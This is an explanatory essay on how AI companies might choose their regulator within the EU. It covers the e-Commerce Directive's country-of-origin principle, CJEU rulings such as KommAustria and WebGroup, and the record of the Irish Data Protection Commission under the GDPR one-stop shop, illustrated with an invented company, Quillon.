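# How AI companies can choose their regulator, and what that does to the enforcement of AI safety rules

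## What does it mean for an AI company to choose its regulator?

Jurisdictional arbitrage means choosing where a company is established or operates so that it faces more lenient laws or a more lenient regulator. Companies did this in tax and gambling long before it was a concern in AI. An AI developer has unusual freedom to do this, at least on paper, because it can train a model in one country, run it on computers in another and sell access in dozens more. Each of those countries may have some claim to regulate the developer.

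Quillon, an invented company, trained its model in California. It sells access in Europe through a subsidiary in Dublin, where forty people sign contracts and handle complaints. The model runs on servers in Singapore. A customer in Italy uses the model to break into a hospital's network in Turin, and the attack spreads to other hospitals. Who may order Quillon to cut off the service or withdraw the model?

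That depends on which of Quillon's connections the law treats as decisive. Ireland looks like its home state, the country where a provider has its establishment, and Italy is a host state, a country where people use the service. An establishment is a stable presence from which a company really carries on its business. Under the European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000), neither the location of the servers nor the availability of the website in a country counts as an establishment, which rules out Singapore. Dublin counts if the forty people there really provide the service. If Californians run everything and the Dublin office only forwards invoices, Quillon may have no home state in the EU. Data protection law has required less. *CJEU Applies Broad Territorial Scope to EU Data Protection Law*, by the law firm Hunton, describes the Weltimmo case, in which the EU's Court of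 Justice held that even minimal activity through stable arrangements is enough, and that a single representative can suffice. This low threshold helps a company that wants an establishment in a friendly country, but it also helps a host state that wants to treat the company as established there. In Weltimmo, the company turned out to have an establishment in Hungary, where it did business.

If Dublin is a real establishment, two rules may favour Quillon. Under the country-of-origin principle, an online service is subject to the law of its home state, and other member states generally may not restrict it. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. If the model had leaked patients' records, the Irish regulator would run the case and the Italian regulator would work through the Irish one. The EU's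 law on online platforms has a similar rule, with an exception for the largest services. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the exception is meant to avoid dependence on the states where many of these services are based, chiefly Ireland.

Under the destination principle, by contrast, the law of the place where people use the service applies. The EU's AI Act mostly works like this. It covers models and systems that a provider places on the EU market, and systems whose output people use there, wherever the provider is based. Bertuzzi and Miller (2026), in *AI companies face trans-Atlantic regulatory ‘sandwich’*, describe the result for companies like Quillon, which are subject to California law because they develop their models there and to EU law because they sell them in the EU.

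Harmonisation and pre-emption determine how much room Italy or California has to set its own rules. Harmonisation replaces differing national rules with one EU rule. Under full harmonisation, a member state may not add to that rule or subtract from it. Pre-emption occurs when a higher-level law displaces a lower-level one on the same matter, as when a US federal statute overrides a state law.

So the AI Office, part of the European Commission, would enforce the duties that the AI Act attaches to the model itself against Quillon. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that EU-wide enforcement still needs national authorities for tasks such as coercive measures on national territory. Italian prosecutors could pursue the attacker under criminal law, but an arrest would not shut down the model.

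### Softer law and softer enforcement

A company that picks its location can gain two different things, and discussions of arbitrage often run them together.

A company that chooses its regulator can gain a softer rule. In the classic European example, the Brydes, a couple living in Denmark, formed a company in England in 1992 with a share capital of £100. It never traded there. They asked to register a Danish branch through which it would do all its business, which would avoid the Danish requirement of 200,000 kroner in paid-up capital. Nobody disputed that this was the purpose. In *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that Denmark could not refuse the registration. For AI, the rules differ mainly between blocs. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), contrasts the EU's graded duties with China's control of content in advance,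 Washington's turn toward deregulation, and a South Korean act that leaves much of its substance to later, secondary rules.

A company that chooses its regulator can also get a more lenient enforcer of the same rule. The clearest evidence that enforcers of the same rule can differ comes from American banking. Banks with a state charter alternate between a state supervisor and a federal one, on a schedule the law fixes in advance. The banks do not pick their examiner and the rules do not change, so a gap in ratings has to come from the examiners. *Inconsistent Regulators*, a study of these rotations, found that federal supervisors downgraded the same banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors also upgraded banks more often, which undid part of the federal downgrades. An earlier version of the study reported more bank failures in states with more lenient supervision,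 but this is only a correlation, since those states may differ in other ways. The ratings gap is evidence that state supervisors are more lenient, but it doesn't show that companies seek out leniency, because these banks could not choose their supervisor.

Customs is closer to the European situation. National authorities apply a single EU customs law, and importers are free to choose where their goods enter. The European Court of Auditors reported in *Customs controls* (2021) that in 2019 some member states checked less than 1% of standard import declarations before releasing the goods, while others checked more than 60%. A low share does not prove laxity, since a country may target its checks better or import safer goods. But the auditors also found that states can have a financial reason not to check. A state that runs checks but fails to recover the duty from the importer often bears the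 cost itself, while a state that runs no checks may face no consequences. The auditors warned that importers may favour entry points with fewer controls. In one British fraud case involving undervalued textiles and shoes, the Commission put the potential loss of duties at €2.7 billion over six years.

Harmonisation leaves this untouched because it replaces only the text of the rule. Enforcers' staff, budgets and priorities stay national, and so do their incentives, since the home state pays for an investigation that mostly protects people elsewhere. In 2018 the EU tried to harmonise customs checks as well as customs law, with a binding decision on how to select imports for inspection. In the five member states that the auditors visited, the decision had not significantly changed how officials selected imports, and it allowed every state to reduce the number of checks to fit its resources.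 Full harmonisation may even strengthen a company's incentive to choose its regulator, because once the rules are identical across the EU, a different enforcer is the only regulatory advantage it can still get by moving from one member state to another.

EU member states differed widely in how ready they were to enforce the AI Act when it began. By early 2025 only three of the 27 had designated both of the national authorities that the Act requires, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), and 14 had named none by the deadline. Spain built a central AI agency, while Finland divided the work among its existing sectoral regulators. These differences matter most for the AI systems that national bodies supervise, and much less for the most capable models, which the AI Office supervises.

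### Three ways to choose

Quillon made three decisions about place, and each could in principle change who regulates it.

An AI company can choose its regulator by choosing where to establish itself. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe how such choices can reinforce themselves. Ireland promoted itself as a low-tax, low-regulation location within the EU. Technology companies came, paid high salaries and raised exports, which gave Ireland more reason to accommodate them, while other EU countries bore part of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then had a motive to match Ireland's offer. Choosing a location this way helps a company only where the law gives the home state some priority, through the country-of-origin principle or a lead authority. An office in Dublin makes little difference where the destination principle governs.

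An AI company can also choose where to train and host its model. The precedent is Google Books, for which Google scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on the fair-use defence, and showed snippets to readers in Europe. Google escaped liability in the EU because European copyright law is territorial and the copying had happened elsewhere. Lancieri and colleagues treat the scanning as the counterpart of training a model, and consider it an open question whether EU copyright law covers training that takes place abroad.

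Moving servers has worked less well as a way to avoid a law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how Google argued that an Illinois biometric privacy law did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. Legislators can also extend the law to data stored elsewhere. After an American court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it.

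A company can also keep a model out of a market whose rules it dislikes, as Apple and Meta did when they held back models from Europe and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Lancieri and colleagues distinguish this from evasion, which they define as moving an activity to a laxer jurisdiction while still hoping to supply customers in the stricter one. Withdrawal is a costly way to avoid a rule because the company gives up revenue, but it can still be an effective threat.

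### Which harms are at stake

The harms that matter here are those that frontier models, the most capable of their time, could cause or help to cause on a large scale. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code by which providers can show that they comply with the AI Act, lists four "specified systemic risks". Three of them are central to the question of who may stop a model:

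- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for instance by lowering the barriers for people who could not otherwise build them;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The fourth is large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour. The weapons, cyber and control risks also appear in *Recital 110* of the AI Act's preamble.

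Most of what is known about choosing a regulator in Europe comes from privacy and gambling, where late enforcement can do more good than it can for the harms that AI safety rules address. The Commission's chapter lists several features that systemic risks may have. They can materialise faster than anyone can respond, set off chain reactions, be difficult or impossible to reverse, and start from a small number of people or events. When a casino unlawfully takes a player's money, a court can order it to pay the money back, even years later. A data protection authority that takes four years over a case can still impose a fine and make the company change its practice. These remedies don't undo all the harm, since nobody can recall leaked medical records and gambling debts ruin lives, but they still help. If an attack shuts down hospitals over a weekend, enforcement afterwards can do little except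 warn the next company, so some authority needs to have the power, staff and information to act beforehand.

An AI model can also harm people in countries where the company has no customers. Even if Quillon had never offered its model in Italy, a customer in another country could still have used it against the hospital in Turin. Rules that apply to companies selling in a country therefore protect its people fairly well from a bad product, but much less well from a model used as a weapon.

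The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under these duties. With so few, a single company's choice of location could put a sizeable part of frontier AI under one authority. One well-staffed supervisor could also plausibly oversee them all, which would be impractical with thousands of websites.

### Why arbitrage has to be shown

A company can lawfully choose its location. In *Centros*, the Court of Justice of the European Communities held that forming a company in the member state with the least restrictive company law, and opening branches in others, cannot in itself be an abuse of the right of establishment. National courts may deny that right to someone who abuses it, but they must judge each case on objective evidence, and doing no business in the state of registration is not enough to prove abuse. However, the Brydes had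 avoided rules on forming companies, which the court expressly distinguished from rules on carrying on a trade or business. A duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities looks much more like a rule on carrying on a business, so *Centros* gives a company no general right to escape such duties by registering elsewhere.

Companies also choose locations for reasons other than the regulator. An American firm may pick Dublin for its tax rate, its English speakers, or its supply of workers trained at other technology companies. Lancieri and colleagues judge that evasion is "relatively rare" even among firms that deliver digital goods, partly because companies know that governments can extend the reach of their laws in response. Yew and colleagues catalogued ways around the AI Act, but found little documentation of anyone using them and relied on precedents from other fields. They wrote in 2025,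 when much of the Act did not yet apply, so the lack of cases is weak evidence about what companies do under full enforcement.

Some of the most forceful predictions of arbitrage come from AI companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the belief that safety oversight makes a country fall behind in the AI race, cites a warning by OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to jurisdictions with minimal oversight. A company that gives this warning has an interest in lighter rules at home and can give it without planning to move, so the warning is better evidence of how companies bargain than of where they will go.

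Showing arbitrage in a particular case would take a real difference between two jurisdictions and some sign that the company acted on it, such as a move soon after a new rule, an internal document, or a structure with no other sensible purpose. Whether the choice weakened enforcement is a separate question that doesn't depend on motive. Even if Quillon went to Dublin purely for the tax rate, the Irish regulator still handles its data protection cases, and if that regulator is slow, Italian users wait just as long.

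## When do the rules of a company's home country prevail in the EU?

Data protection has its own system for sharing out cases. For most other national rules on online services, a company like Quillon would rely on Article 3 of the *Directive on electronic commerce*, usually called the e-Commerce Directive. The European Union adopted the directive in 2000, when online shops and advertising were the typical online services, and has not changed Article 3 since. Article 3 establishes the country-of-origin principle for online services and lets host states depart from it only against individual services and for a short list of reasons.

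### How Article 3 works

Article 3 protects "information society services", which are services normally provided for payment, at a distance, by electronic means and at the recipient's individual request. The payment need not come from the user, so a free search engine funded by advertising qualifies. Television broadcasting does not qualify, because viewers don't request programmes individually. Neither does medical advice that requires a physical examination.

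The article applies to national requirements within what the directive calls the coordinated field. This field covers almost any requirement for starting or running an online service, including rules on permits, the provider's conduct, the quality or content of the service, advertising and liability. The requirement need not be specific to the internet. The field does not cover rules on goods themselves, their delivery or offline services.

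Within this field, Article 3(1) obliges the home state to make its providers comply with its own national law. The directive's preamble adds that the home state's authority must protect all EU citizens, not only its own. Article 3(2) forbids other member states from restricting the service for reasons within the field. The EU has not aligned many of the national rules in the "coordinated field", despite its name. If Italy has a strict rule on some danger and Ireland has none, the Irish authority has no rule to enforce against a company based in Ireland, and the Italian authority may not apply Italy's general law to it. By choosing its home state, a company can therefore get weaker rules as well as weaker enforcement.

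Article 4 bars every member state, including the home state, from requiring prior authorisation for an online service, unless the authorisation scheme also covers other activities. A national licence for online chatbots alone would probably breach this rule, even when applied to companies based in the country that introduced it. The rule does not stop the EU itself from legislating differently.

Article 3(4) lets a host state depart from the rule if it meets all of these conditions:

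1. The measure is necessary for public policy (which includes fighting crime and protecting minors), public health, public security or consumer protection.
2. It targets "a given information society service" that harms one of those interests or presents a serious and grave risk to it.
3. It is proportionate.
4. The host state has asked the home state to act, and the home state has done nothing or too little.
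5. The host state has notified the home state and the Commission of what it intends to do.

In an urgent case, the host state may act before taking the last two steps, but it must then notify the home state and the Commission as quickly as possible and explain why the case is urgent. The directive does not define urgency or set a deadline for the home state to answer a request. The Commission examines whether each notified measure complies with EU law. The host state may go ahead in the meantime, but the Commission will ask it to stop if it finds a conflict.

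Criminal investigations and court proceedings are exempt from the request and the notification. After the attack on the Turin hospital, an Italian prosecutor could seek evidence from Quillon without first contacting the Irish authorities.

### Austria's platform law

How much a host state can do depends on the meaning of "a given information society service". If the phrase can cover a whole category, such as all social networks, a host state can legislate for foreign companies as long as it follows the procedure. If it covers only a particular service, the state has to proceed company by company.

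Austria tested this with a law on communication platforms that came into force in 2021. It required Austrian and foreign platforms to set up a procedure for handling reports of illegal content, let users have removal decisions reviewed, publish regular reports, and appoint a responsible person who knew enough German to deal with the authorities. SCL's *CJEU rules that a member state may not subject a communication platform* (2023) reports a maximum fine of €10 million. Platforms with fewer than 100,000 registered users and less than €500,000 in turnover in Austria were exempt.

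The Irish subsidiaries of Google, Meta and TikTok asked the Austrian regulator KommAustria to declare that the law did not apply to them. KommAustria declared that it did. The companies lost in the first court and appealed to Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a general law could count as a measure against a "given" service.

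In *Google Ireland and Others* (2023), often called the KommAustria case, the CJEU held that a host state cannot apply a law covering a whole category of online services to providers based in other member states. The judges relied partly on the wording of the E-Commerce Directive, which allows exceptions for a "given" service, in the singular. The directive also requires a host state to ask the home state to deal with a provider before acting itself, and it can hardly do that for every provider in a category, including ones nobody has identified. Finally, the judges reasoned that if every host state could legislate for foreign services, a provider would have to follow the laws of its home state and of each country where it had users, which would bring back the obstacles the directive was meant to remove.

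Szpunar (2023) made a further argument in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, the non-binding advice that the court receives before it decides. A separate EU procedure already requires member states to notify the Commission of draft general rules for online services. If Article 3(4) also covered general rules, states would have to notify the Commission of the same law twice.

The CJEU ruled against Austria without weighing whether its law was useful. It accepted that general measures of this kind might combat content that seriously harms minors or incites hatred, but held that host states may not adopt them for foreign providers. Since such laws are not allowed in principle, courts do not need to examine whether they are necessary. The Austrian court had also asked whether an urgent measure becomes unenforceable if the state never sends the notification. The CJEU left that question open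 because it no longer affected the outcome.

### Age checks on pornography sites

A French dispute then required the court to decide what host states can still do. French criminal law prohibits making pornography accessible to minors. Sousa (2026) explains in *Grand Chamber clarifies age verification obligations, the country-of-origin principle and intermediary liability* that the French media regulator, Arcom, received the power to send formal notices requiring websites to check their users' ages. Two Czech companies that run pornography sites, WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, challenged the measures before the Council of State, France's highest administrative court. The Council of State referred the case to the CJEU together with one about Coyote, a French driving-assistance service. Coyote objected to a decree that let the authorities temporarily ban it from relaying, within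 a limited area, user alerts that could reveal certain police operations.

The CJEU ruled on both cases on 16 June 2026. It held that the directive applied to France's rule even though the rule belonged to criminal law. According to the court's press release, *Information society services* (2026), the coordinated field covers in principle any requirement for offering or running an online service. ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) reports that France therefore may not apply its general criminal prohibition to sites established in other member states. It reports that a formal notice to a named company is different, because it is a measure against a given service, even if the regulator sends it to carry out a general law.

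The judges accepted that protecting minors is a matter of public policy and that the ban on police alerts is a matter of public security. They considered an order to introduce age checks proportionate if the site had not already taken the protective measures listed in EU audiovisual law. But unless the matter was urgent, France still had to ask the Czech Republic to act first, and to notify both the Czech Republic and the Commission. The CJEU left it to the Council of State to check whether France had met these conditions.

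The Star's headline, *France can enforce porn site age checks, EU court says* (2026), is accurate only with those conditions added. French courts had already been siding with the regulator. A week earlier, Musset (2026), in *Coup dur pour Pornhub*, reported that the Paris administrative court had rejected challenges by Pornhub's owner, Aylo, to the age-check duties. That decision came before the CJEU set out the conditions, so it is weak evidence that France has met them.

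The WebGroup judgment softens KommAustria considerably. A host state can write a general standard, apply it at once to its domestic companies, and extend it to companies in other member states by sending each one a notice. Whether this works depends on the number of companies and how quickly their home states respond. An Italian administrative court stopped the regulator from applying age checks automatically to sites based elsewhere in the EU, according to Particle.news' *Italian Court Delays Age-Verification Rules for EU-Based Porn Sites*. The regulator first had to ask each site's home state to act. In the meantime, sites in Italy and outside the EU had to comply, while the biggest EU-based platforms could keep asking visitors to declare their own age. Mohsin (2026), in *How to balance freedom of expression and child protection*, compares these rulings with British and American ones and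 sees courts converging on the view that child protection is vital but states must still follow the correct procedure.

### What this means for chatbots

The directive predates chatbots, so whether they count as information society services depends on how the definition applies to them. Quillon's hosted model seems to fit easily. Customers pay for it and use it at a distance, computers process and store the data, and each prompt is an individual request. A free chatbot would also qualify if it is part of a business, like a free search engine. An interface that lets other companies build the model into their software would qualify too, because the directive counts professional users as recipients of a service. An AI agent that works for days on one instruction is still acting at someone's request. A system that contacts people who never asked for anything would be harder to fit within the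 definition.

Article 3 applies less clearly to other ways of supplying a model. If Quillon lets customers download the model, offering the download looks like an online service. But the model then runs on the customer's own machine, so Quillon may no longer be providing a service at a distance. If a manufacturer builds the model into a surgical robot, safety standards for the robot are rules on goods, so Article 3 does not stop Italy from applying them.

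Suppose that Italy passed a law requiring every chatbot provider to test its models for their ability to help with cyberattacks, send the results to an Italian agency twice a year, and employ a safety officer who speaks Italian. The AI Act might itself prevent such a law. Even if it did not, Italy could not apply the law as a whole to a provider established in Dublin, although a competitor in Milan would have to comply. The duties fall within the coordinated field because they concern the provider's conduct and the quality of its service, and they apply to a category of services, as the Austrian duties did.

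Italy could still issue an order that names Quillon. After the attack in Turin, it could cite public security and crime prevention as grounds for requiring Quillon to block certain requests or suspend the service in Italy until it had fixed the problem. The age-check ruling suggests that whether the order was proportionate would depend partly on which safeguards Quillon already had. If Italy could plausibly claim urgency, it could issue the order the same day and notify Ireland and the European Commission afterwards.

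Italy could act even before an attack, because a serious and grave risk is enough. But to show such a risk, Italy would need to know what the model can do, and Quillon would have most of that information. The directive requires Ireland to answer another member state's requests for information as quickly as possible, but the Irish authorities can only pass on what they have collected. Cutting off Italian customers would also not stop an attacker in Portugal from using the model.

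A provider with no establishment in the EU cannot invoke the principle. Article 3(2) protects services "from another Member State", and under its preamble the directive should not apply to providers established outside the EU. If Quillon sold to Italians directly from California, Article 3 would not prevent Italy from applying its whole chatbot law to the company, though Italy might have trouble collecting a fine from a company without staff or assets in Europe.

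This gives a foreign AI company a legal reason to open a real office in a member state with light rules, since the office shields it from the general laws of the 26 others. A subsidiary can be enough. The companies that won the KommAustria case were Irish subsidiaries of larger groups, and the CJEU treated them as established in Ireland without discussing where the groups were headquartered.

A company's choice of home country has limits. A company with several offices counts as established where it provides the service from or, if that is hard to determine, where its activities for that service are centred. Quillon could not run its chatbot from Paris and claim Irish law just by having a sales team in Dublin. The preamble also cites earlier case law that allows a host state to act against a provider that directs all or most of its activity there and chose its establishment to avoid that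 state's law. This could apply to a company based in Dublin that sold only to Italians. It would rarely apply to a frontier developer with customers across Europe, whatever its reasons for choosing Ireland.

### Where the principle does not apply

The directive does not cover gambling for money, taxation, cartel law, or questions that EU data protection law covers. An online casino with a Maltese licence therefore cannot use Article 3 to avoid German or Austrian gambling law.

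In other areas, including copyright and obligations in consumer contracts, the directive applies but the country-of-origin principle does not. If Quillon's chatbot reproduced articles from an Italian newspaper, Article 3 would not stop the newspaper from relying on Italian copyright law. An Italian who subscribes to the chatbot at home keeps the mandatory contract protections of Italian law even if Quillon's terms refer to Irish law. The consumer contract exception covers an unfair cancellation clause but not a duty to test the model before release, because that duty is not an obligation under the contract. The hospital in Turin could not use the exception either, because the directive defines a consumer as a person acting outside their trade or profession.

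### The case for and against home-state control

The best argument for the principle is that it helps small companies. Five people in Tallinn who build a tutoring chatbot can offer it across the EU after studying Estonian and EU law. Without the principle, they might need to file reports with 27 agencies and appoint a local representative for each before earning anything. The directive's preamble names small and medium-sized enterprises as the companies with most to gain from electronic commerce. It also argues that supervision at the source protects the public better, which has some merit because the home authority is closest to the company's staff and records. In the KommAustria judgment, the CJEU added that member states are supposed to trust one another's supervision, which they would stop doing if each could impose its own rules on companies based in the others.

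The main argument against home-state control is that the home state bears little of the harm. As with customs checks, Ireland would pay for supervision that mostly protects people elsewhere, such as patients in Turin. The law clearly requires the home state to protect all EU citizens, but Article 3 does little to enforce that duty beyond letting a host state step in when the home state fails.

The small-company argument is also weak in the leading case, because Austria had exempted the smallest platforms and the companies that defeated its law were Google, Meta and TikTok. The argument is weaker still for frontier models, which have only a handful of providers, each able to afford lawyers in every member state. Differing national rules would be a problem even for them, since 27 different tests for dangerous capabilities would take up the time of scarce experts and could conflict. But that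 is a reason to have one demanding EU rule, as the Digital Services Act now provides for platforms, rather than to rely on whatever the home state requires.

The exception in Article 3(4) is also more useful for AI developers than it was for pornography sites, because there are so few developers that a regulator could prepare a file on each one. The regulator would still have to find the danger without the home state's access to the company. Unless the matter was urgent, it would also have to wait for an answer from the home state's government, which would have less reason to investigate.

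## What happened when online platforms were supervised from Ireland?

The GDPR has applied since May 2018 with largely the same text in every member state, so a company that picks Dublin over Paris mainly gets a different enforcer. Google, Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X all run their European business from Ireland, which has made the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) the enforcer for most of the large platforms.

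### How the one-stop shop works

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop" system, a company's lead authority depends on where it has its main establishment (Article 56). The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes this as typically the company's central administration, or the place in the EU where it takes the key decisions about data processing. A headquarters that takes no such decisions does not count. In January 2019 the French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million without going through Ireland, because Google's Dublin office did not yet decide how Android handled people's data. Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data the same month, and Ireland led later cases.

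So if Quillon's model leaked the records of patients in Turin, the DPC would lead only if the Dublin office really decided what happened to the data. If Californians decided, Quillon would have no lead authority and could face all 27 national ones. If Dublin decided, a patient's complaint would go through these steps:

1. The patient complains to the Italian authority, which forwards the complaint to the DPC and stays involved as a "concerned" authority.
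2. The DPC investigates and sends a draft decision to every concerned authority, as Article 60 requires.
3. The other authorities have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". If they do, the DPC must amend its draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit.
4. Under Article 65 the Board settles the dispute, normally by a two-thirds majority, and its decision binds the DPC.
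5. The DPC issues the final decision within a month, and the company can appeal in the Irish courts.

The other authorities can outvote the DPC, but they can't object until it produces a draft decision, so the DPC controls the pace of the case. As the lead authority, it also gathers most of the evidence.

A host authority has limited power to act alone. In 2015 the Belgian authority sued Facebook in Brussels for tracking people across other websites, including people without a Facebook account. Once the GDPR applied, Facebook argued that only the Irish authority could pursue it. In *Facebook Belgium* (case C-645/19), decided in 2021, the CJEU largely agreed. A host authority may bring a case about cross-border processing in its own courts only where the GDPR gives it the power to act, mainly in local or urgent cases, and it must follow the cooperation procedure. The court added that a lead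 authority may not ignore the views of the others.

In urgent cases, Article 66 lets a concerned authority impose measures on its own territory for up to three months and ask the Board for a final decision. Norway, which applies the GDPR without being in the EU, used this power in July 2023. Meta had lost a case in Ireland over its legal basis for targeted advertising, but the Norwegian authority considered that Meta was still breaking the law and banned the practice in Norway. In late October, the Board ordered Ireland to impose a ban across the European Economic Area. A host state could thus protect its own residents at once, while people elsewhere waited about three more months.

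### WhatsApp, from complaint to court

WhatsApp's case went through every step of the ordinary procedure. After May 2018, users and non-users complained to the DPC about how the messaging service handled their data. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026), the DPC opened a general investigation in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp gave people enough information. In December 2020, the DPC sent its draft decision to the other authorities, proposing a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Some objected, and the DPC referred the dispute to the Board.

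On 28 July 2021 the Board required the DPC to find additional violations and impose a substantially higher fine (PPC Land, *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs*). The DPC fined WhatsApp €225 million on 20 August. The investigation had taken two years to produce a draft, and the rest of the process, including the dispute between regulators, took eight months.

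WhatsApp then sued the Board. In December 2022 the EU's General Court dismissed the case, holding that the Board's decision was only an intermediate step and that WhatsApp should challenge the DPC's final decision in Ireland. On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling, because the Board's decision had bound the DPC and left it no discretion. More than seven years after the investigation began, it sent the case back to the General Court, which had not yet examined whether WhatsApp broke the law.

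A company can now contest the same fine in two places, by suing the European Data Protection Board in the EU courts in Luxembourg and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) in the Irish courts in Dublin. Large platforms were already doing this. The Board's *Clarity in action* (2026) lists 15 cases before the EU courts in which the Board was a party in 2025. Meta, its subsidiary WhatsApp, or TikTok had brought ten of them, and the DPC had brought three.

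### Complaints, inquiries and fines

Since 2018 the DPC has received 2,189 cross-border complaints and has been the lead authority for 1,927 of them. People lodged two thirds of these with an authority in another country. By the end of 2025 the DPC had concluded 1,519, or 79%, but the backlog grew that year because it received 315 complaints as lead authority and concluded 208. An amicable resolution ended 163 of those 208 complaints, and a formal decision ended six. An amicable resolution can get people their data faster, but it does not establish whether the company broke the law.

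The DPC also runs larger inquiries, some of them on its own initiative. It had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025. It completed seven cross-border decisions that year, including the six on individual complaints. One fined TikTok €530 million for sending European users' data to China, four issued reprimands, and two found no infringement. In another case, someone asked Meta in 2018 for data it held about them. The DPC reached a preliminary draft decision in October 2025, and Meta challenged the draft in court two months later.

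The Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a running table of penalties, allows a rough estimate of how long these inquiries take, because most inquiry numbers appear to contain the year and month the inquiry opened. WhatsApp's begins with 18-12, for December 2018. The ten platform fines with such a number took from 19 months to just over six years from opening to decision, with a median of about three years. This estimate leaves out inquiries that are still open, so the typical inquiry probably takes longer.

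By April 2026 the DPC had imposed €4.04 billion in fines, and the Irish state had collected about €20 million. The only large platforms that had paid a fine were Meta (€17 million) and Twitter (€450,000). Under Irish law a company owes nothing until a court confirms the fine, and an appeal stops collection. Companies have 28 days to appeal, according to The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026). The low collection rate therefore results from Irish procedure and the companies' readiness to litigate, and is not evidence that the DPC is reluctant to punish.

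Courts can also delay the part of a decision that would protect people. The DPC gave TikTok six months to bring its transfers to China into line with the GDPR or suspend them. TikTok told the Irish High Court that complying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025 the court put both orders on hold until it had heard TikTok's appeal, on condition that TikTok gave users more information about the transfers. The DPC appealed, and the Irish Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. A company that chooses Ireland also chooses the courts that decide whether an order takes effect while the company appeals.

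The same inquiry showed how much a lead authority depends on what the company tells it. TikTok had maintained that its staff in China accessed European data only remotely. In April 2025, after the DPC had sent its draft to the other authorities, TikTok disclosed that some of the data had been on Chinese servers, and the DPC had to open a second inquiry.

### Was Ireland too lenient?

Critics believe that companies went to Ireland for lenient enforcement and got it. *Free, Open, and Untouchable* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that the pressure to impose heavy fines clashed with Ireland's need to stay attractive as a low-tax location. The article cites no case in which this clash changed a decision. Ireland's financial interest is less one-sided than a customs authority's, because the fines go to the Irish treasury. The DPC's annual funding is about €29 million, so one large fine would pay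 for it many times over.

The Board's interventions are better evidence. Between 2020 and 2023 it settled nine disputes between authorities under Article 65, and eight of them concerned Irish drafts. In each of the eight it required the DPC to add a finding, impose a fine or raise one. In several cases the difference was large:

| Case | Final decision | Fine in the DPC's draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|
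| Twitter, late notice of a data breach | December 2020 | €135,000–275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, information for users | August 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, targeted advertising | December 2022 | €46–59 million | €390 million |
| Facebook, transfers to the United States | May 2023 | none | €1.2 billion |

The DPC has imposed the largest data protection fines in the EU, as its defenders point out, but its total would have been much smaller without the Board. In these four cases alone, the final fines exceeded the highest amounts the DPC had proposed by about €1.7 billion, which is more than 40% of all the fines it has ever imposed. Ireland's share of the disputes is weaker evidence, because the authority that leads the biggest cases will also have the most contested ones.

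The DPC also resisted some of the Board's instructions. In December 2022 the Board told it to investigate how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board could correct a draft decision but not order a new investigation. In January 2025 the General Court rejected that argument, so other authorities can now force a lead authority to widen an inquiry.

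A fairly close comparison of speed comes from four similar complaints that the privacy group noyb filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. They said that Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp each forced users to consent. France fined Google eight months later, in a decision that also covered another group's complaint. The DPC decided the other three complaints in December 2022 and January 2023, after more than four and a half years. France could decide alone, without the cooperation procedure that the DPC had to follow, and Meta's legal arguments differed from Google's. But the DPC took more than three years just to produce a draft decision in the Facebook case, so the cooperation procedure explains only part of the gap.

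Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB 2025 Report Signals Shift Toward Simpler GDPR Compliance* reports that in 2025 Ireland issued four fines worth nearly €531 million and France 84 worth €486 million, together almost 90% of the EU total. Ireland had the higher total, but nearly all of it came from the TikTok decision. Most of France's came from two fines over cookies and advertising, against Google and Shein. France could impose those itself because the one-stop shop does not cover the EU's separate cookie rules. Both companies have Irish subsidiaries, so this is some evidence that host states pursue large platforms when the law lets them.

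The DPC's other defence is that it prevents violations. The Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026) reports that DPC commissioner Dale Sunderland told a conference that companies had mostly accepted its recommendations on AI products before launch, and that it had gone to court when one did not. The DPC counted 498 supervisory contacts with or about multinational technology companies in 2025. If those contacts kept harmful features off the market, they did more good than a fine five years later would have. But the count does not show what the companies would have done without them.

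There are signs of growing agreement between the DPC and the other authorities. McMahon's *EDPB 2025 Annual Report Recent Trends* notes that 2025 was the second year in a row in which the Board issued no binding decision, and that the Board sees this as growing consensus. In 2025, another authority objected to an Irish draft about Microsoft, and the DPC revised it until everyone accepted it. The absence of disputes could also mean that other authorities object less often, and the totals are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

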